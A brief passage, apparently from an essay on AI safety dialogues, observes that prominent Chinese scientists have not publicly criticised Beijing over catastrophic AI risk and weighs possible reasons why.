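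None of the prominent Chinese scientists in these dialogues appears to have publicly accused Beijing of neglecting catastrophic risk, an accusation Western scientists often make against their own governments. They may agree with Beijing's approach, fear the consequences of criticizing it, or think private advice works better. Foreigners have no reliable way to tell which.
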